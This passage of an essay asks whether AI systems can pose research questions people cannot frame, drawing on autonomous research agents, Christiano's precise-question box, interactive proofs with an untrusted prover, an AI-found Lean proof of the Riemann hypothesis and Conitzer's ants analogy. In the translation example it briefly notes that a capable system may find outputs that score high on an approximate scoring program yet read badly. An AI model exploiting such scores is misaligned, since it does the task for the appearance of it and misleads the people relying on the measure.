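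Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) went further by having an AI agent choose a question, investigate it and write a paper, with up to 12 hours for the draft. In the instructions, Fujimura hinted at social problems that the agent could study with open data but did not name a topic. Fujimura reports all five runs of the final system, which avoids the common problem of reporting only successes.

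The agent began by listing at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024. For each one it looked for a field where people could now judge something they could not before, and it wrote at least twelve questions. It then checked and scored them, and showed the best five to another AI model for criticism. The criticism never changed which question the agent chose, but each time it changed how the agent compared or measured things.

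The five runs produced 77 candidate questions. The agent discarded most of them for one of these reasons:

- It could not get access to the technology or its results. It dropped a question about whether software for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls because it could not download the software.
- No public data could show whether an answer was correct.
- The answer followed from a definition.
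- Earlier research had already covered something very similar.

The first two reasons fit the requirement that a good question have an answer somebody can find. The other two count directly against the strong claim, because the agent rejected questions when it or somebody else already had most of the answer. "Unpredictability" was also one of the qualities that decided which question won.

The agent did not fully meet this standard. Fujimura had two other AI models review the finished papers, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they called the main result partly predictable from the study's design. The reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a workshop, which is easier to get into than a major conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

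The runs also kept using the same data, although none had access to the others. Four of the five chosen questions involved AlphaEarth, a dataset summarising satellite images, and the last two relied on the same inventory of American wetlands. The runs may have favoured questions that were easy to study with available data. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who led the development of an early robot scientist, says that people are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". He gives no measurements to support this. Fujimura's results fit King's claim, but he had asked for public data that could confirm the answers, which pushes any researcher, human or AI, towards tractable questions.

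People also strongly influenced the topics in other ways. Fujimura ran 13 earlier versions of the system. In one run with computer science as the field, 7 of the 15 candidates were about saving storage and similar problems, which closely resembled the limits of the computer the system ran on. After he removed the field and added a sentence about social problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about society. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift. Still, the agents chose their own questions only within an area that a person had picked.

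The first version had no set area, and the agent chose mathematics. It came up with two candidates and picked a variation on the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday. In the agent's version, some birthdays are more common than others. It had three hours and finished in about 12 minutes. The system both posed and solved the problem, but the problem was familiar and used only familiar concepts. King points out that programs were already generating mathematical concepts and conjectures in the 1970s. He considers it unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not give it.

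## Whether AI could answer questions people cannot frame

An AI that invented its own concepts could use them to ask about things for which people have no words. To benefit, people would need a way to ask for the answer without being able to state the question themselves, and they would then have to check and understand the answer. The AI might form the question easily and still be unable to explain the answer to anyone.

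"Cannot frame" can mean that people cannot frame a question yet or that they never could. The ancient Greeks could not ask about the half-life of californium, but later people learned to, whereas an ant never will. The more hopeful arguments are mostly about the first kind of question, and the more pessimistic ones about the second.

### A box that solves precise problems

*Asking Precise Questions* (Christiano, 2011), a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a box that works on each question like a million Einsteins cooperating for a century, but can solve only precisely specified problems. The user writes a program that scores possible answers, and the box looks for the answer with the highest score. "Find a program that plays Go well" is too vague for the box, but it would accept "Find a program that beats this particular Go program, even with a nine-stone handicap."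 Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, had in mind an Isaac Asimov story in which machines do all the technical thinking and people only look for questions to give them.

In Simon's terms, the box is an excellent generator that relies on its users for tests, so the recognition claim is true of it by design. But the strong claim is false of it, because anyone who can multiply can write a program that scores proposed factors of a 600-digit number.

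Christiano asked what people would do with a single question, and doubted that it could solve any of humanity's real problems. One commenter pointed out that a user can combine a million questions into one by adding up their scores, so the real restriction is being unable to ask a follow-up. Christiano also asked what people would do with unlimited access, which removes that restriction.

Another commenter half remembered Sheckley's story and its moral, that by the time you know precisely what to ask, you are most of the way to the answer. Somebody replied with a hunch that this isn't true. People formulated their first precise questions only in the twentieth century, the reply says, but at some "tipping point" answering precise questions will be enough to extend what people can describe precisely. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

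1. People can put a question to the box if they can write a program that scores the answers.
2. Some answers help them write scoring programs that they could not write before.
3. Those programs make new questions possible, and some of the new answers help in the same way.
4. Past a certain point, this continues without any other source of new questions.

Translation shows how the second step could work. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a translation good, but people could collect thousands of translations rated by human judges and ask the box for a short program that predicts the ratings. That program could then score translations. But the box may find translations that score high and read badly, because the program only approximates what the judges wanted.

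The fourth step depends on how many new questions each answer makes possible. Suppose people start with 100 precise questions. If each answer leads to 0.9 new ones on average, they will run out after 1,000 questions in total. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round of answers will produce about 11,700 new questions, and later rounds will produce even more. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 1, and it could fall as the easier questions are answered.

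The argument also assumes that computation alone can supply the new questions. Rescher's examples support the idea that answers make new questions possible, but in those examples chemists also had to make californium, and Dufay needed a piece of copal. The box could design experiments, but somebody would have to carry them out. Even an endless supply of new questions need not lead to the one people care about. People could keep finding new questions about prime numbers forever without getting closer to a precise question about virtue.

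Still, the box shows how a question in familiar terms could lead to an unfamiliar concept. Le Verrier might have asked it for the shortest formula that fits every recorded position of the planets, and received one that made sense only in terms of curved spacetime. But he might also have received a patched version of Newton's law. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall found that he could account for Mercury's orbit by supposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power of about 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's incorrect formula is much easier to write down than Einstein's.

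### An answerer that can suggest a better question

Sheckley's Answerer could not untangle a confused question and answer a better one instead. People who build AI systems have no reason to copy this rule. An ordinary chatbot can rephrase a question, ask what the user meant, or bring up something the user did not mention. If the finder of the letter asked a chatbot who wrote it, the chatbot could point out that "wrote" is ambiguous.

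A system that can do this can also respond to a much more general request, such as "What should we be asking that we are not?" People can make this request even when they cannot frame the question it would uncover. It is like the "somebody else" entry on the finder's list, except that the finder is now talking to someone who may know about Edith. Christiano's box could not accept the request, because nobody can write a program that scores how important a question is.

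An AI system has already gone beyond its instructions in a modest way. Anthropic asked its model Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude did not solve it, but it produced a different result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research. The mathematicians had not asked for this result, although they could have understood the question it answered.

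An AI that is allowed to volunteer information must choose among countless true statements, so it needs a good idea of what its listeners would want to know. The listeners must also be able to learn the concepts involved. Freeing Answerer from his builders' rule would have helped Lingman and Morran, but it might have done little for Lek, since Sheckley's narrator says Lek could not have followed the explanation.

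### How a weak questioner can test a strong answerer

People who rely on a far more capable answerer also have to decide whether to believe it. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s using interactive proofs, in which an honest verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a prover that may have unlimited computing power but cannot be trusted.

Aaronson describes an example that involves graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. A wizard, Merlin, tells King Arthur that two graphs with 10,000 dots each are not isomorphic. Arthur cannot check this by trying every renaming, because the number of renamings has 35,660 digits. So they do the following:

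1. Arthur tosses a coin in private to pick one of the two graphs.
2. He shuffles the names of its dots at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin says which graph Arthur started with.
4. They repeat this as many times as Arthur likes.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, Merlin can always tell which one Arthur picked. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy contains no clue about Arthur's choice, so Merlin has to guess and will be right half the time. The chance that Merlin passes k rounds with a false claim is 1/2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

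The chance that Merlin's claim is false is a different number, because it also depends on Arthur's prior. If Arthur at first thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, the odds are now about a million to one in its favour. If he at first gave it a one-in-a-million chance, the odds are now about even.

Arthur knows the answer to every challenge he sets because he tossed the coin. That is why the challenges work, just as a teacher can set a good test because she knows the answers. But he doesn't know whether the graphs are isomorphic, and he learns this, with very little doubt, from someone he doesn't trust. So the strong claim is true of each challenge, but not of the question the challenges help him answer.

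The method also works for problems that don't involve graphs. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that conversations like this can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long.

As Aaronson points out, however, the method fails if Merlin can see the coin tosses. Arthur also gains no understanding of what makes the graphs different, and he cannot use Merlin's replies to convince anybody else. Most importantly, he must be able to state the large question before the conversation starts, which he can do here because he has both graphs and knows what "isomorphic" means. An interactive proof can therefore help people check an answer they could never have found, but only once they have a precise question.

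### Answers that people can check but not yet understand

A commenter in the 2011 discussion worried that the box would produce proofs nobody could follow, such as a 100-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was harder to understand than the hypothesis was to prove directly.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every logical step, and that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Mathematicians therefore have an excellent test for recognizing a correct proof, and they confirmed this one within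 a day. Kevin Buzzard, who helped confirm it, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that they know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

A human, Bernhard Riemann, framed the hypothesis in 1859. Mathematicians prized it partly because they expected the answer to require concepts they did not have. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. It is too soon to say whether the new proof contains new concepts. The mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, but at first glance he thought the new proof used completely different ingredients.

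The commenter was right about the first two weeks but may turn out to be wrong about the long run. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he chose the general approach before Claude overtook him and expects others to simplify the argument massively.

Physicists have had more time to study answers of this kind. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, was looking for a way to produce a particular quantum state with lasers, crystals, lenses and mirrors. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes how he and his colleagues spent months at the blackboard without success. Krenn had read about software that invents cooking recipes, so he wrote a program called Melvin to do the same with laboratory equipment. It found a design overnight. His supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, noticed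 that the design was asymmetric although the state they wanted was symmetric, and thought a bias toward symmetry had kept people from finding it. Getting the experiment to work took another four years. Robert Fickler, a colleague on the project, thought Melvin had contributed speed more than insight. He felt the team could have come up with the design too, but admitted that they hadn't.

Krenn's team already knew what state they wanted and could calculate whether a design would produce it. They had not thought of using an asymmetric arrangement, and they got that idea by asking a question that did not mention asymmetry.

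Understanding such designs takes longer than checking them. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) reports that it usually takes weeks to work out the physics behind one. Krenn and two colleagues later used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, and found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing detectors. They could verify the calculations by hand and with software, but after half a year they still did not understand why the designs worked.

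Krenn and Champion use "understand" roughly as the philosopher Henk de Regt does, to mean being able to see what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculations. This idea led Krenn's group to write another program, Theseus, which draws experiments as simplified graphs. People can usually understand its solutions at once. The group saw from one of them how to produce a more complicated kind of quantum state as well.

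The success of Theseus suggests that people sometimes fail to understand an answer because of how the AI presents it. Krenn and Champion therefore want researchers to build a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, draw diagrams and set exercises. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for people to understand the detectors, and the evidence so far comes from one group's experience, not a controlled comparison. Melvin's success is good evidence that people can take in ideas they lacked, but not that a machine can frame questions they cannot, because Melvin searched through arrangements of equipment that people had described to it.

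### Whether an AI would think of the question

The historian Dan Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, doubts that current chatbots lead people to new questions, because their designers built them to answer. His example is the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who asked in 1967 how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the small bays. On the west coast, each halving of the ruler's length adds about 19% to the total, so the measurements never settle on a single figure. Mandelbrot developed this work into fractal geometry, the study of shapes that look similar at every scale. Cohen thinks an AI trained on everything published before 1966 would not have been curious about the coastline.

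This is a guess, and there is some reason to doubt it. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had already found that Spain gave the length of its border with Portugal as 987 km, while Portugal gave it as 1,214 km. A program like Mao's, which looks for papers that contradict each other, might well have detected this discrepancy. Getting from there to a new geometry is much harder. But any schoolchild could have asked the question about the coast, and the new concept came with the answer.

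Cohen is more hopeful about tools that people have yet to build. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who thought that new questions come from repeated encounters with anomalies, observations that do not fit existing theories. A library's search page could show a few items that an ordinary search would miss, or a program could read everything on a topic and report what nobody has studied. People would still have to frame the questions themselves, so such tools could help with questions that people cannot frame yet, but not with any that they could never frame.

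Some sceptics think no AI could go further than this, because intelligence is a kind of search and a search can find only what its space contains. The premise is true, but the space can be enormous. There are about 10²⁸⁶³ ways to fill a page with 2,000 letters and spaces. These include every question that anyone could state and explain on one page of English, but it is difficult to recognise a good question among them.

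The sceptics have a better point here, since speed is of little use to a searcher who cannot tell when she has found something. People handle the same problem with rough tests, such as surprise or disagreement between experts, and an AI can use these too. But if its developers select the questions that human judges like best, they will tend to discard the ones people cannot understand. Judges would also struggle to tell a question they could never understand from nonsense, much as the medieval physician could not tell that his question about yellow bile had no answer.

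Krenn told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that it was very difficult to see how programs like his could produce a change as deep as Einstein's theory of gravity. He added that nobody fully understands how people make such changes either, but he was optimistic that machines eventually would make them too. His caution seems reasonable for programs that search a fixed list of equipment, but less so for systems that can run experiments and then revise their own concepts, as Dufay did.

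### Answers that are out of reach for any mind

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to frame a question and still not be able to answer it. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) describes five kinds of obstacle, and greater intelligence removes only some of them.

| What is missing | Example | What a superintelligence could do |
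|---|---|---|
| An idea | A proof that nobody has found | A great deal |
| Resources | An experiment that costs too much | Waste less, but still pay for the rest |
| Data | The writer of a letter that burned unread | Infer more from any traces that remain |
| Agreed values | What to do when people want different things | Explain the trade-offs, but not settle them |
| A shortcut | Which gas molecule will hit a patch of glass at noon | Little more than follow the process step by step |

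The limits can be severe in chaotic systems, even for someone who knows the laws of physics perfectly. Suppose each collision between billiard balls multiplies an error in their direction by ten. Someone who knows the starting angle to 100 decimal places loses track of the balls after about 100 collisions, and would need 200 decimal places to follow them for 200. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of people standing near an ideal billiard table makes the balls' motion uncertain after six or seven collisions.

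These are good reasons to reject the idea that a superintelligence would be Answerer, who knows everything. But the examples are all questions that people can easily frame, so we learn little from them about questions that people cannot frame. The same obstacles may apply to some of those, and others may be easy for a mind with the right concepts. rfarell also concedes that the relevant theorems concern the worst case, so they don't settle whether any particular problem has a shortcut, and often the only way to find out is to look for one.

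### Ants and people

The most pessimistic view is that a superintelligence would be to people as people are to ants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who exist to serve ants and are allowed only to give them information. The humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, but when a fungus starts killing the colonies, the humans cannot explain infectious disease. The ants cannot frame the question that would save them, and they could not understand the answer.

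One objection is that people, unlike ants, have language, writing and institutions that let each generation build on the last. With enough time, and help from AI, they might come to understand anything important. Conitzer replies that this holds only if nothing important is fundamentally beyond human learning, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can understand, since they still have no good intuitive grasp of it after a century.

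Quantum physics seems a poor example, because physicists who cannot picture what is happening still use the theory to make predictions and ask new questions, including the one Krenn gave Melvin. Unlike ants, people can also define terms, suspect that they are missing something, and test an untrustworthy expert. None of this proves that people can grasp every concept, and examples cannot settle the matter because, as Conitzer says, any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of.

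Even the ants could benefit from knowledge they cannot understand. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony. This helps a little, but many colonies still collapse because the humans are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug. People have benefited much more from things they did not understand. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it worked, and patients could tell that it worked because they felt no pain.

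A superintelligence could turn an answer that people cannot understand into instructions they can carry out. People would ask in their own terms how to prevent deaths from a disease, follow the instructions, and see whether deaths fell. This works when people already know how to measure the benefit. Otherwise, they could not tell good advice from bad.
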